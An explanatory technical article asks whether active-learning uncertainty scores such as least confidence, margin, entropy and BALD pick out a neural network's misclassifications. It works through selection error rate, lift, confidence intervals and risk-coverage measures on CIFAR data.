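# Do Uncertainty Scores Find a Neural Network's Mistakes? Testing Active-Learning Scores Against Misclassification

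## What active learning does and what counts as a mistake

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which the algorithm chooses the examples it learns from. Its purpose is to reduce the work of labelling. Photographs are easy to collect, but before a program can learn to recognise what they show, a person called an annotator has to label each one with the correct answer. In some fields this takes an expert a long time. Settles (2009) reports in *Active Learning Literature Survey* that marking the individual sounds in a speech recording can take 400 times as long as the recording itself, or nearly seven hours for one minute of audio. An algorithm that picked only the most instructive examples would spare the annotator most of that work.

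A toy problem shows how many labels active learning can save in principle. Suppose every number between 0 and 1 belongs to one class if it is below an unknown threshold and to another if it is above. Finding the threshold to within a thousandth from randomly drawn numbers takes on the order of a thousand labels. An algorithm that chooses which numbers to label can start with 0.5, then take the midpoint of whichever half must contain the threshold, and so on. Each label halves the interval, so about ten are enough. Hino (2020), in *Active Learning*, gives this example and warns that not every problem allows gains of that size.

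Each midpoint in the toy problem is also the number whose class is hardest to guess from the labels so far. Uncertainty sampling, the most common rule for real data, similarly selects the examples where the current model is least certain and requests their labels. The rule is based on the expectation that a model is wrong more often on examples where it is uncertain. Researchers can test this by having the model predict the selected examples and counting how many predictions differ from the true labels.

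### One round of pool-based active learning

Most applied work uses pool-based active learning, in which the algorithm has a small labelled set and chooses examples to label from a large unlabelled collection, the pool. One round goes as follows.

1. Train a model on the labelled set. In the first round this set is usually a random draw.
2. Run the model on every example in the pool and give each one an acquisition score, a number meant to express how much its label is worth.
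3. Send the highest-scoring examples, the batch, to the annotator, and move them with their new labels into the labelled set.
4. Retrain the model on the larger set, often from scratch.
5. Measure its accuracy on a separate test set that never supplies training examples.

The next round then begins with the retrained model. The image experiments in *probly* (2026), a software library and benchmark for uncertainty estimates, start with 1,000 labelled images and add 1,000 in each of nine rounds, for a total of 10,000. The researchers repeat the whole procedure five times. *Soft Strategy Selection for Batch-Mode Active Learning* (2026) starts with 500 labels, adds 500 in each round, and trains the network for 50 epochs (passes through the labelled set) each time. Both use a ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network with 18 layers.

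In such experiments, the labels already exist, and the program hides each one until the algorithm selects its image. This makes mistakes easy to count, because every image in the pool has a recorded true label.

Active learning with deep networks selects examples in batches because retraining after every label would take far too long, and one label hardly changes such a network anyway. But as Hino points out, the highest-scoring examples may all resemble one another, so the annotator labels nearly the same picture many times.

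Accuracy after a round of active learning means little without a baseline that uses the same number of labels. The standard baseline is random selection, where the batch is drawn from the pool at random and the model is retrained and tested in the same way. In an example from Settles, a program learns to tell messages about baseball from messages about hockey. After 30 labels, its accuracy is 0.810 with uncertainty sampling and 0.730 with random selection. Random selection is still a stronger baseline than it sounds, because it preserves the pool's mix of common and rare kinds of example, which uncertainty sampling gives up.

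The comparison is fair only if everything else stays equal. In *Gradient-Discrepancy Acquisition for Pool-Based Active Learning* (2026), all methods within a run share the same initial labelled set and pool. *Cleaning the Pool* (2025) reports gains over random selection, in percentage points, at each round. The model must also be the same, as an example in *probly* shows. Ensembles, which average the predictions of separately trained networks, clearly beat a single network that used one of the best uncertainty rules. But ensembles with randomly selected labels already matched that single network, so most of the advantage came from a better predictor and little from which images the algorithm chose.

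### From raw scores to a mistake

For each image, an image classifier computes a raw score for every class on a fixed list. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. A class k with raw score z_k therefore gets the probability p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). For example, if the scores are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for frog, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%.

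The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, here cat. The confidence is that probability, 67%. A misclassification, or mistake, is a predicted label that differs from the true label. Predicting cat for a dog counts as one mistake whether the network puts 34% on cat and 33% on each of the other classes, or 99% on cat. Accuracy is the share of images the network labels correctly.

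Softmax always divides 100% among the classes on the network's list, whatever the picture shows, and nothing in the calculation ensures that the resulting probabilities are accurate. Only the differences between scores matter, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same 67%, 24% and 9%. A network can therefore be highly confident and wrong. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) reproduces two photographs that a network called EfficientNet gets wrong, one with 83% on "typewriter keyboard" and the other with 88% on "stone wall". Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy over many predictions, so that predictions made at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and a network may lack it.

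### CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10H

Much of the evidence on uncertainty and mistakes comes from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton drew both from a larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images. CIFAR-10 has ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has a hundred finer classes, such as apple, beaver, willow and worm. Each collection has 50,000 training images, which serve as the pool in active-learning experiments, and 10,000 test images.

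The number of classes changes the problem considerably. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and CIFAR-100 has 500, so 1,000 randomly chosen labels cover about a hundred images of each class in CIFAR-10 but only about ten in CIFAR-100. Some class boundaries are also matters of convention. On the official download page, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, Krizhevsky explains that automobiles include SUVs, trucks include only big trucks, and neither class includes pickup trucks.

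Both collections give each image a single label, which doesn't show how clear the picture is. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, a dataset of many people's labels for each image in the CIFAR-10 test set. They chose CIFAR-10 partly because its low resolution makes people disagree. They recruited 2,571 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and each person sorted 200 images into the ten classes. After the researchers dropped 14 participants who failed attention checks, 511,400 judgments remained, between 47 and 63 for each image and 51 on average. The dataset shows, for example, whether everyone labeled an image "cat" or whether thirty people answered "cat" and twenty "dog".

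*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) uses these votes as a reference for the true label probabilities. This is reasonable, though some stray votes must be misclicks, since the instructions asked people to be quick as well as accurate. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) shows a few test images whose official label contradicts the human votes, apparently because the official label is wrong. A network's sensible answer on such an image still counts as a mistake.

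CIFAR-10H covers only the test images, while the active-learning pool usually comes from the training images. To check whether people also found the selected images ambiguous, researchers have to score and select from the test set instead.

### Two sources of uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain because its label is ambiguous or noisy, as when fifty people disagree about it, or because the model has had too few training examples. Researchers call the first kind aleatoric uncertainty, and more data cannot remove it. The second kind, epistemic uncertainty, comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may put 50% on each answer in both cases, but a dictionary can settle only the question about the word. Active learning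 should in principle target epistemic uncertainty.

The line between the two is less firm than the coin suggests, because it depends on what one holds fixed. If images are limited to 32 by 32 pixels, the uncertainty about a blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog is aleatoric, but a sharper photograph would settle many such cases. "More data" is also vague. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves with a small constructed example that unlimited data from one source can leave a model's epistemic uncertainty unchanged while a single label from another source removes it. For example, a pool of only daytime photographs may be useless for night-time scenes, however carefully the algorithm chooses from it.

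### Uncertain, wrong, worth labelling

Discussions of active learning often conflate three properties of an image: whether the model is uncertain about it, whether the model is wrong about it, and whether its label is worth having. The model is uncertain if its probabilities are spread over several classes or if several versions of the model disagree. The label is worth having if a model retrained with it would make fewer errors on new images. Uncertainty can be computed without the label, but checking whether the model is wrong requires the label, and checking whether the label is worth having also requires retraining the model.

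An image can have some of these properties without the others, in most of the possible combinations. The examples in this table are invented, but each is an ordinary picture for a ten-class problem like CIFAR-10.

| Uncertain? | Wrong? | Worth labelling? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | An airliner seen head-on. The labelled set has only side views, and the network narrowly prefers "bird". The pool and the test set contain many more head-on airliners. |
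| Yes | No | Yes | A frog half hidden by leaves. The network picks "frog" at 41% against 38% for "bird", and many similar pictures are just as close. |
| Yes | Yes | No | A brown blur that half of all people would call a cat and half a dog. |
| No | Yes | Yes | An ostrich. The labelled set has only birds in flight or on branches, so the network puts 97% on "deer", and does the same for every other ostrich. |
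| No | Yes | No | A clear photograph of a horse that the dataset lists as a deer. The network answers "horse". |
| No | No | Yes | A plain sailing boat, early on, when the labelled set has only four ships. |
| No | No | No | One more side view of a family car, after hundreds of others. |

Uncertainty sampling does well on the airliner and the frog. It also uses labels on the blur, which counts as a mistake or not depending on which of two equally good answers the dataset records. The serious failure is the ostrich, which an uncertainty score ranks near the bottom of the pool, so the annotator never sees it. Judging a selection only by its mistakes would give the blur and the mislabelled horse as much credit as the airliner, and would give the frog and the sailing boat none.

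There is reason to expect a network to make more mistakes when it is less certain. If its probabilities were accurate, a hundred images with a confidence of 60% would contain about forty mistakes, and a hundred with a confidence of 99% would contain about one. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that, under suitable assumptions, a model's uncertainty is an estimate of its own expected loss. They add that this estimate comes from the model itself and is not guaranteed to be accurate, and they distinguish uncertainty from performance, which one can measure only against something outside the model.

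Finding a model's mistakes is different from finding useful images to label. A mistake concerns only the current model and one image, while active learning, as Paplhám and colleagues define it, aims to reduce the retrained model's errors over all the data it will meet. A model can be badly wrong about an image that resembles almost nothing in the test set, and correcting that mistake would barely change the test accuracy.

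The first question is whether a model's uncertainty about an image predicts that the model is wrong about it. The second is whether, if so, the number of mistakes in a batch can stand in for how much a network would learn from the batch. A good result on one does not settle the other. Answering the first requires only the predictions and labels of the selected images. Answering the second requires training a new network for every batch being compared, several times over to average out chance. Much of the appeal of counting mistakes is that it avoids this training.

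## How uncertainty and disagreement scores are computed

Uncertainty sampling began as a way to guess which examples a classifier gets wrong. Researchers already knew that training on these examples can help, but they couldn't identify them in an unlabelled pool. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, based the guess on the classifier's own probability estimates. They wanted to find the headlines on a given topic, such as Burma or savings bonds, among about 319,000 news headlines. In each round, they labelled the four headlines whose estimated probability of belonging to the topic was closest to 0.5, two above and two below. After 249 rounds, they had labelled 999 headlines. The method needed up to 500 times fewer labels than random selection.

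A probability near 0.5 is the obvious sign of uncertainty when there are two classes, but with ten or a hundred classes there are several reasonable measures, and they can rank the same images in opposite orders.

### Scores from one prediction

The three standard scores use the softmax probabilities p_1 to p_C that a network assigns to the C classes for an image. The largest of these probabilities is p_max, and the second largest is p_next.

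Least confidence is the probability that the network leaves to everything except its predicted label:

LC = 1 − p_max

Culotta and McCallum used it in 2005 to choose texts for training a program that labels sequences of words. It takes no account of how the remaining probability is divided. Margin brings in the runner-up:

margin = p_max − p_next

A small margin means a close contest, so the algorithm selects the images with the smallest margins. This rule goes back to Scheffer, Decomain and Wrobel, who used it in 2001 to extract information from text. Entropy uses the whole list:

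H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

A class with probability 0 contributes nothing to the sum. Claude Shannon introduced entropy in his 1948 theory of communication as a measure of the average information needed to report an outcome. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln C (1.609 for five classes), when all classes are equally likely.

Suppose a network with five classes gives three images the probabilities below. (There is no image C, because that letter stands for the number of classes.)

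| Image | Probabilities | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.48, 0.02, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.777 |
| B | 0.45, 0.28, 0.27, 0, 0 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 1.069 |
| D | 0.52, 0.12, 0.12, 0.12, 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 1.358 |

Least confidence ranks the images B, A, D, margin ranks them A, B, D, and entropy ranks them D, B, A, the reverse of margin. If only one image could be labelled, each score would therefore select a different one. Image A is almost a tie between two classes, and margin measures only the gap between them. Image D has a clear favourite, but the other 48% is spread over four classes, which raises its entropy.

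With two classes, the three scores always rank images the same way. The second probability is 1 − p_max, so each score depends only on p_max and ranks an image higher the closer p_max is to 0.5. The differences grow with many classes. If a network with a hundred classes gives one class 70% and divides the other 30% evenly among the rest, the entropy is 1.99. An image with probabilities of 34%, 33% and 33% on three classes has an entropy of only 1.10, although its highest probability is much lower. Raj and Bach (2021), in *Convergence of Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, observed that researchers still had no wide consensus on which function to use.

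### Votes in a committee

Lewis and Gale acknowledged that a single classifier tends to underestimate the true uncertainty. Many classifiers may fit the same few labels equally well, and training only one of them does not measure how much their predictions differ. Query by committee, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed in 1992, addresses this for problems with two classes. The program draws two classifiers at random from all those that fit every label so far, and requests an example's label only if the two predict different classes. Either label rules out one of the two, along with every other candidate that makes the same wrong prediction.

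The purpose of query by committee is to shrink the set of candidate models as fast as possible. Hino reports that Seung and his colleagues used statistical physics to show that, with an unlimited committee, the error falls exponentially with the number of labels. The theory assumes that labels have no noise and that a perfect classifier exists, and Lewis and Gale doubted that real tasks meet these conditions.

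With more than two members, the program can count votes, where each member's vote is its predicted label. If f of T members vote for the most popular class, the variation ratio is

variation ratio = 1 − f / T

Freeman introduced the statistic in 1965. Chitta, Alvarez and Lesnikowski (2018), in *Large-Scale Visual Active Learning with Deep Probabilistic Ensembles*, compute it and four other scores from the same group of networks on CIFAR images. The statistic is coarse: with five networks, it can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, so thousands of images in a large pool will tie and the program has to break the ties some other way.

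The term "variation ratio" has a second meaning, so published results that use it may not be comparable. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data* (Gal, Islam and Ghahramani, 2017) averages several predictions and defines the variation ratio as one minus the largest averaged probability, which is the least-confidence score of the average. If five networks each put 60% on cat and 40% on dog, all five vote for cat, so the vote-based ratio is 0, but the second definition gives 0.40.

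Vote entropy, a finer measure, applies the entropy formula to the share of votes each class receives and divides by the largest possible value, so the result runs from 0 to 1. *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (Argamon-Engelson and Dagan, 2011; first published in 1999) explains its purpose with coloured coins whose chance of heads depends on the colour. Four models estimate the red coin's chance of heads at 0.55, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.60. All four predict heads, so the vote entropy is 0. For the blue coin, the estimates are 0.45, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.55, so the votes split evenly and the vote entropy is 1.

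Flipping the blue coin again is the better use of money, because more flips could change the prediction. More flips of the red coin would almost certainly leave the prediction at heads, even though the models estimate that this prediction will be wrong more than 40% of the time. The models in a committee can therefore agree completely on a prediction and still estimate a high probability that it is wrong.

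### Where the several predictions come from

A neural network has millions of weights, so nobody can list all the settings that fit the labels. Two common approximations each produce several predictions for the same image, from which one can compute any of the scores.

Monte Carlo dropout gets them from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step, and normally it stops once training is over. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, keep it running at prediction time and pass the image through the network T times. Each pass uses a different random selection of units and gives somewhat different probabilities. The final prediction is their average:

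p̄_k = (1/T) Σ_t p_k^t

where p_k^t is the probability of class k in pass t. The method requires no change to training. Gal and Ghahramani wanted it because people often mistake a single softmax output for the model's confidence. They sketch a two-class problem in which all the training data lie within a narrow range. Far outside that range, the one curve that the network has learned gives an input a probability of 1 for one class. Other curves that fit the data as well would spread apart there, and averaging over them gives a less certain answer. The paper shows that, if dropout precedes every layer of weights, the network is mathematically equivalent to an approximation of a Bayesian model, one that keeps a whole probability distribution over functions instead of choosing a single function.

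A deep ensemble gets its predictions from several separately trained networks. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends five. Every network trains on the whole labelled set, and the networks differ only in their random starting weights and the random order in which they see the examples. In the paper's experiments, results got worse when each network trained on a random resample of the data, a common practice with other ensembles. Such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Training five networks takes five times as much computation as training one, and active learning repeats that training in every round.

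Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had two aims: good calibration, and greater uncertainty on images unlike the training data. Neither aim mentions active learning.

### BALD

Averaging hides the reason for the uncertainty. An average of 50% cat and 50% dog can come from passes that all hesitate, or from confident passes that contradict one another. BALD, short for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, separates the two cases. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, introduced it, and Gal and colleagues adapted it to image networks by estimating it from dropout passes:

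BALD = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σ_t H(p^t)

The first term is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the individual passes.

Suppose two passes over one image give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.693. Each pass alone has an entropy of 0.325, so BALD is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. For a second image, both passes give (0.5, 0.5). The average and the individual passes all have an entropy of 0.693, so BALD is 0. The two images have the same average, which implies a 50% chance that the prediction is wrong. Least confidence, margin and entropy give both images the same score when computed from the average, while BALD ranks the first near the top of the pool and the second at the bottom.

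Houlsby and colleagues wanted the label that would most reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. Computing this reduction directly would mean updating the model for every candidate example and every label it might receive. But the average reduction, called mutual information, is the same as the average reduction in uncertainty about the label from knowing the parameters. The formula above computes it this second way, using only the current model's predictions. The formula is also algebraically identical to an older committee score, the average divergence of each member's probabilities from the committee's average. Settles credits that score to McCallum and Nigam (1998).

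Houlsby and colleagues tested BALD on artificial data with a block of noisy points along the boundary between two classes. Selecting by entropy did poorly because it favors points with noisy labels. BALD did not have this problem. On many of the real datasets, entropy did about as well as BALD, which Houlsby and colleagues attribute to those datasets being mostly free of noise.

BALD avoids noisy points, which makes it worse at finding mistakes. A two-class model gets a point wrong half the time when its label is equally likely to be either class, and BALD is designed to give such points low scores. It can even rank a safer prediction above a riskier one. If two passes give (0.95, 0.05) and (0.45, 0.55), the average is (0.70, 0.30), which implies a 30% chance of error, and BALD is 0.168. If both passes give (0.50, 0.50), the chance of error is 50%, but BALD is 0. A low error rate among the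 images that BALD selects therefore doesn't show that BALD is failing at the task it was designed for.

### Which score should rank mistakes best

Let q_k be the true probability that an image's label is k, which the votes in CIFAR-10H approximate. If the network predicts class m, the chance that it is wrong is

chance of error = 1 − q_m

Suppose the network's probabilities are the true ones, so that p_k = q_k for every class. The predicted class m has the largest probability, so q_m = p_max and the chance of error is 1 − p_max, which is the least-confidence score. The expected number of mistakes in a batch is the sum of these chances, so for any batch size, choosing the images with the highest least-confidence scores gives the most mistakes on average.

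Under this assumption, the network would misclassify about 55% of images like B, 50% of images like A and 48% of images like D. Ranking by entropy would put D first, although it is the least likely of the three to be misclassified. Ranking by margin would put A first, and would also put A ahead of an image with probabilities 0.30, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10, whose prediction would be wrong 70% of the time. In the hundred-class example, ranking by entropy would put an image with a 30% chance of error ahead of one with a 66% chance.

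No rule that uses only the list of probabilities can find more mistakes than least confidence if the probabilities are right on average for each list. For example, among all the images for which the network gives B's list, 45% must belong to the first class, 28% to the second and 27% to the third. The probabilities do not need to be true for each individual image.

Training pushes a network towards such probabilities because, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues explain, the usual training loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the stated probabilities equal the true ones. If 70% of a certain kind of picture are cats and the rest dogs, a network that puts 70% on cat has an average loss of 0.611, and one that puts 90% on cat has 0.765. But a training set has only one recorded label for each image, so a network large enough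 to memorise those labels can lower its loss further by putting nearly 100% on every one of them, and may then be overconfident on images it has not seen.

### Why calibration is not enough

Ordinary calibration is a weaker condition than the one in the derivation. It requires only that the confidence, p_max, match the average accuracy of all predictions made at that confidence. Suppose a network gives 80% confidence to 1,000 images. It always classifies 500 of them correctly, and it classifies the other 500, which are harder, correctly 60% of the time. It is right on about 800 images, so it is calibrated at that confidence. But all of the roughly 200 mistakes are among the harder 500, and least confidence gives both groups the same score.

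A network that classifies 90% of images correctly and assigns 90% confidence to every prediction is perfectly calibrated, but ranking its predictions by confidence finds mistakes no better than picking images at random. Conversely, a network that assigns 99% confidence to predictions that are right 90% of the time, and 95% to predictions that are right 60% of the time, is badly calibrated, but sorting from lowest to highest confidence still puts its riskier predictions first.

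This is how another score can beat least confidence in practice. Among images with a confidence of about 50%, close two-way contests like A might be wrong more often than scattered predictions like D, even if half of the whole group is wrong, as calibration requires. Margin would then find mistakes that least confidence misses. Similarly, images on which several networks disagree might be misclassified more often than their averaged probabilities imply. BALD would then carry extra information about mistakes, although it wasn't designed for that. Checking whether either of these happens requires the true labels.

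Clean labels leave even more room for improvement. If a picture is clear, one class has a true probability of 1 and the others have 0, so the network's chance of error on that picture is either 0 or 1. A network that had the true probabilities would be 100% confident in every prediction and make no mistakes. So if a network makes mistakes on clean labels, its probabilities can at best be right on average.

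This can greatly reduce the number of mistakes a batch contains. Suppose a calibrated network has 60% confidence on 2,000 of the 10,000 clear pictures in a pool and 97.5% on the other 8,000. The first group contains 800 mistakes and the second 200. Least confidence would draw a batch of 800 entirely from the first group and find about 320 mistakes, an error rate of 40%. A perfect detector would fill the batch with mistakes, but it would need information that confidence leaves out, such as label dispersion, which measures how often an image's predicted label changed during training. No such information would help with the red coin, because nobody can know before a flip whether it will land tails.

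## How to measure the error rate of selected samples

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come with true labels, so an experimenter can count how many of a network's mistakes each acquisition score finds. *When Deep Learners Change Their Mind* (Zolfaghari Bengar, Raducanu and van de Weijer, 2021) compared active-learning scores on both datasets this way.

### The check, step by step

1. Train one network on a labelled set, then freeze it.
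2. Take a pool of images that the network did not train on, and hide their labels.
3. Run the network on every image. Record the predicted label and compute the acquisition score.
4. Sort the images from the highest score to the lowest.
5. Take the top k images for several values of k, for example 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000.
6. Bring back the labels and compute the network's accuracy on each of these portions. One minus the accuracy is the selection error rate.
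7. Do the same for images drawn at random and for an error oracle, an imaginary selector that sees the labels and takes only images that the network gets wrong.

The images in step 2 have to be new to the network, since it may have memorised its training images. Some methods choose the images of a batch jointly to keep the batch varied. These methods don't produce a single sorted list, so the experimenter has to rerun the selection for each k.

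Scores with few possible values also need a rule for ties. Suppose 700 images have a variation ratio of at least 0.6, and 350 of them are mistakes. The next 1,500 images have a ratio of 0.4, and 450 of them are mistakes. The top 1,000 then consists of the 700 images and any 300 of the 1,500. Those 300 contain 90 mistakes on average, so the fair count for the top 1,000 is 350 + 90 = 440. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026), a comparison of error-detection scores on CIFAR-10, averages over ties in the same way.

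At every k, the accuracy of random selection is roughly the network's accuracy on the whole pool, so its plot is a flat line. The error oracle selects mistakes first. If the pool contains E mistakes, the oracle's accuracy is zero up to k = E and 1 − E/k after that. In a pool of 10,000 images with 2,000 mistakes, a batch of 2,500 must include 500 correct predictions, so the oracle's accuracy is 20%. At k = 4,000 it is 50%. At k = 10,000 the batch is the whole pool, so every method's accuracy is 80%.

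An accurate network makes few mistakes, so this limit applies even to fairly small batches. Gogulapati trained a ResNet-18 to 92.92% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, which leaves 708 mistakes among 10,000 images. A batch of 1,000 can therefore have a selection error rate of at most 70.8%. Least confidence reached 42.5%, about 60% of that maximum.

### Selection error rate, lift and recall

Suppose a network misclassifies 2,000 of the 10,000 images in a pool, including 450 of the 1,000 images with the highest scores. The selection error rate is 450/1,000 = 45%. The pool's error rate is 20%, so a random batch of 1,000 would contain about 200 mistakes. Lift is the ratio of the two rates, 45/20 = 2.25. Recall is the share of all the mistakes that the batch contains, 450/2,000 = 22.5%. For a fixed batch size k, lift and recall give the same information, because recall equals lift times the share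 of the pool selected, here 2.25 × 10%.

Now suppose a better network makes only 1,000 mistakes on the same pool, and 300 of them are in its top 1,000.

| | Weaker network | Better network |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in the pool | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Mistakes in the top 1,000 | 450 | 300 |
| Selection error rate | 45% | 30% |
| Lift | 2.25 | 3.0 |
| Recall | 22.5% | 30% |

The weaker network's score has the higher selection error rate, but that network also makes twice as many mistakes, so the higher rate doesn't show that its score is better at finding them. If a network misclassified half the pool, even a random batch would have an error rate of about 50%, higher than the rate for either network's score. The *REAL* paper (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for selecting text examples, reports lift for this reason.

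Lift doesn't make the comparison neutral, because an accurate network has more room for a high lift. The maximum lift is one divided by the pool's error rate, which is 5 for the weaker network and 10 for the better one. Another measure is the fraction of the distance from random selection to the error oracle that each batch covers. The weaker network's score covers (45 − 20)/(100 − 20) = 31%, and the better network's covers (30 − 10)/(100 − 10) = 22%, so the order reverses again. When the networks differ, no single measure is enough to decide which score is better. When the network is the same, all these measures rank the scores identically at a given k, since only the number of mistakes in the batch varies.

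A team that labels new data can compute the selection error rate too, by storing the network's predictions and comparing them with the annotator's labels. To compute lift, it also needs the pool's error rate, which it can estimate by labelling a separate random sample. If 200 random images gave an estimate of 20%, the margin of error would be about 5.5 points, so a selection error rate of 45% would mean a lift between 1.8 and 3.1. If the batch has no labels, *Rebuilding Trust in Active Learning with Actionable Metrics* (Abraham and Dreyfus-Schmidt, 2020) suggests roughly gauging how hard it is by measuring how often the classifier agrees with a simple one that copies the label of the nearest labelled example.

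### How precise the counts are

The usual 95% interval for a rate s measured on k images is s ± 1.96 √(s(1 − s)/k). For 45% of 1,000 images, this is plus or minus 3.1 points, or about 42% to 48%, which gives a lift of about 2.1 to 2.4 if we treat the pool's error rate as known. The interval estimates how much the rate would vary if we drew another pool of images from the same source, but not how much it would vary if we retrained the network.

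Small batches give much wider intervals. If 9 of the top 20 images are mistakes, the rate is again 45%, but the interval runs from about 23% to 67%. The formula is also unreliable when the error rate is near 0% or 100%. For a batch of 50 with no mistakes, it gives an interval of zero width, while the exact Clopper-Pearson method, which uses the binomial distribution directly, gives an upper limit of 7.1%.

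The batches selected by two scores on the same network usually share many images, and an analysis that ignores the overlap can miss a real difference. Suppose the top 1,000 images contain 450 mistakes under one score and 430 under another, and the two batches share 900 images. The shared images contribute equally to both counts, so the difference of 20 comes entirely from the 100 images unique to each batch, of which 50 and 30 are mistakes. The interval for the difference is 20 ± 13. Treating the batches as independent samples would give 20 ± 44, which is too wide to rule out that the scores perform equally well.

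A paired bootstrap accounts for the overlap automatically. It draws a new set of images from the pool at random with replacement, recomputes both results on that set, and repeats this many times to measure how much the difference between them varies. Gogulapati did this 2,000 times and found that the tiny advantage of entropy over least confidence could be due to chance.

Reporting the best of many combinations of score and batch size creates another problem, because some combination will look good by luck. Gogulapati compares 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, and requires a bound to hold for all of them at once with 95% confidence. In one case, a rule accepted 846 predictions, of which 15 (1.8%) were wrong. The upper bound on its error rate would be about 2.7% if it were the only rule tested, but rises to 4.0% after allowing for all 315.

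### The same check read from the other end

In selective prediction, a model answers only when it is confident and passes the other cases to a person. Its two basic quantities are coverage, the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk, the error rate on those cases. Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve.

The images that a selective classifier rejects are the ones that uncertainty sampling would send to the annotator. In the example with 2,000 mistakes, selecting 1,000 images leaves 9,000, a coverage of 90%. The batch contains 450 mistakes, so the remaining images contain 1,550, and the selective risk is 1,550/9,000 = 17.2%. In general, if the pool's error rate is p and a share α of the pool has a selection error rate of s, then

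risk of the rest = (p − αs) / (1 − α)

For a given network and batch size, p and α are fixed, so the score that puts the most mistakes into the batch leaves the lowest risk in the remaining samples. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration* (2021) applies the same algebra to human review of online comments. It calls the share of reviewed comments that the model got wrong the "review efficiency". If reviewers correct every mistake they see, the final accuracy is the model's own accuracy plus α times the review efficiency. With the numbers above, that is 80% + 0.1 × 45% = 84.5%.

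Published risk-coverage results can therefore serve as evidence about active-learning scores. Gogulapati counts the mistakes among the predictions that each score would accept. Subtracting these from the total of 708 mistakes gives the number in the selected part. In the table below, "distance" is how far the network's internal representation of an image lies from the average for its predicted class. The combined score merges confidence, entropy and distance using a small statistical model.

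| Images selected | Least confidence | Entropy | Distance | Combined | Random (expected) | Error oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 425 | 427 | 247 | 422 | 71 | 708 |
| 2,000 | 610 | 610 | 439 | 537 | 142 | 708 |
| 3,000 | 665 | 665 | 551 | 597 | 212 | 708 |
| 5,000 | 700 | 700 | 660 | 674 | 354 | 708 |

Least confidence has a lift of 6.0 at 1,000 images and 4.3 at 2,000, so low confidence is a strong sign of a mistake on this network. Even so, the network classifies more than half of the 1,000 images with the lowest confidence correctly.

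A selective classifier may reject half its cases, while an active-learning batch is often a few percent of the pool, so the two usually operate at different points on the curve. Abraham and Dreyfus-Schmidt, for example, add 1,000 images per round from CIFAR collections of 60,000. With batches that small, the risk of the remaining images barely depends on the score. If a network is wrong on 20% of the pool and the batch is 2% of it, raising the selection error rate from 40% to 60% lowers the risk of the rest only from 19.6% to 19.2%. A plot of selective risk can therefore make two scores look equal even when one selects 50% more mistakes than the other.

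### What summary measures hide

Many studies reduce the whole ranking to one number, most commonly AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For error detection, this curve plots the share of all mistakes selected against the share of all correct predictions selected, as k grows. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen mistake has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct prediction, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 for a random order and 1 if every mistake ranks above every correct prediction.

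AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the average selective risk over all coverages, so lower is better. For N images,

AURC = (1/N) Σ_i R_i

where R_i is the error rate among the i images with the lowest uncertainty scores. A random order gives an AURC equal to the network's error rate, r. Even an ideal order, with every mistake ranked as more uncertain than every correct prediction, doesn't give zero, since the mistakes have to enter the accepted set at last. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, show that the ideal value is approximately r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r). Their CIFAR-100 network has an error rate of about 29%, and its ideal AURC is 0.048.

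Subtracting the ideal value gives the "excess" AURC that they propose. Others, including Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, and Paplhám and colleagues, also rescale the result:

normalized AURC = (AURC − ideal) / (random − ideal)

This is 0 for the ideal order and 1 for a random one.

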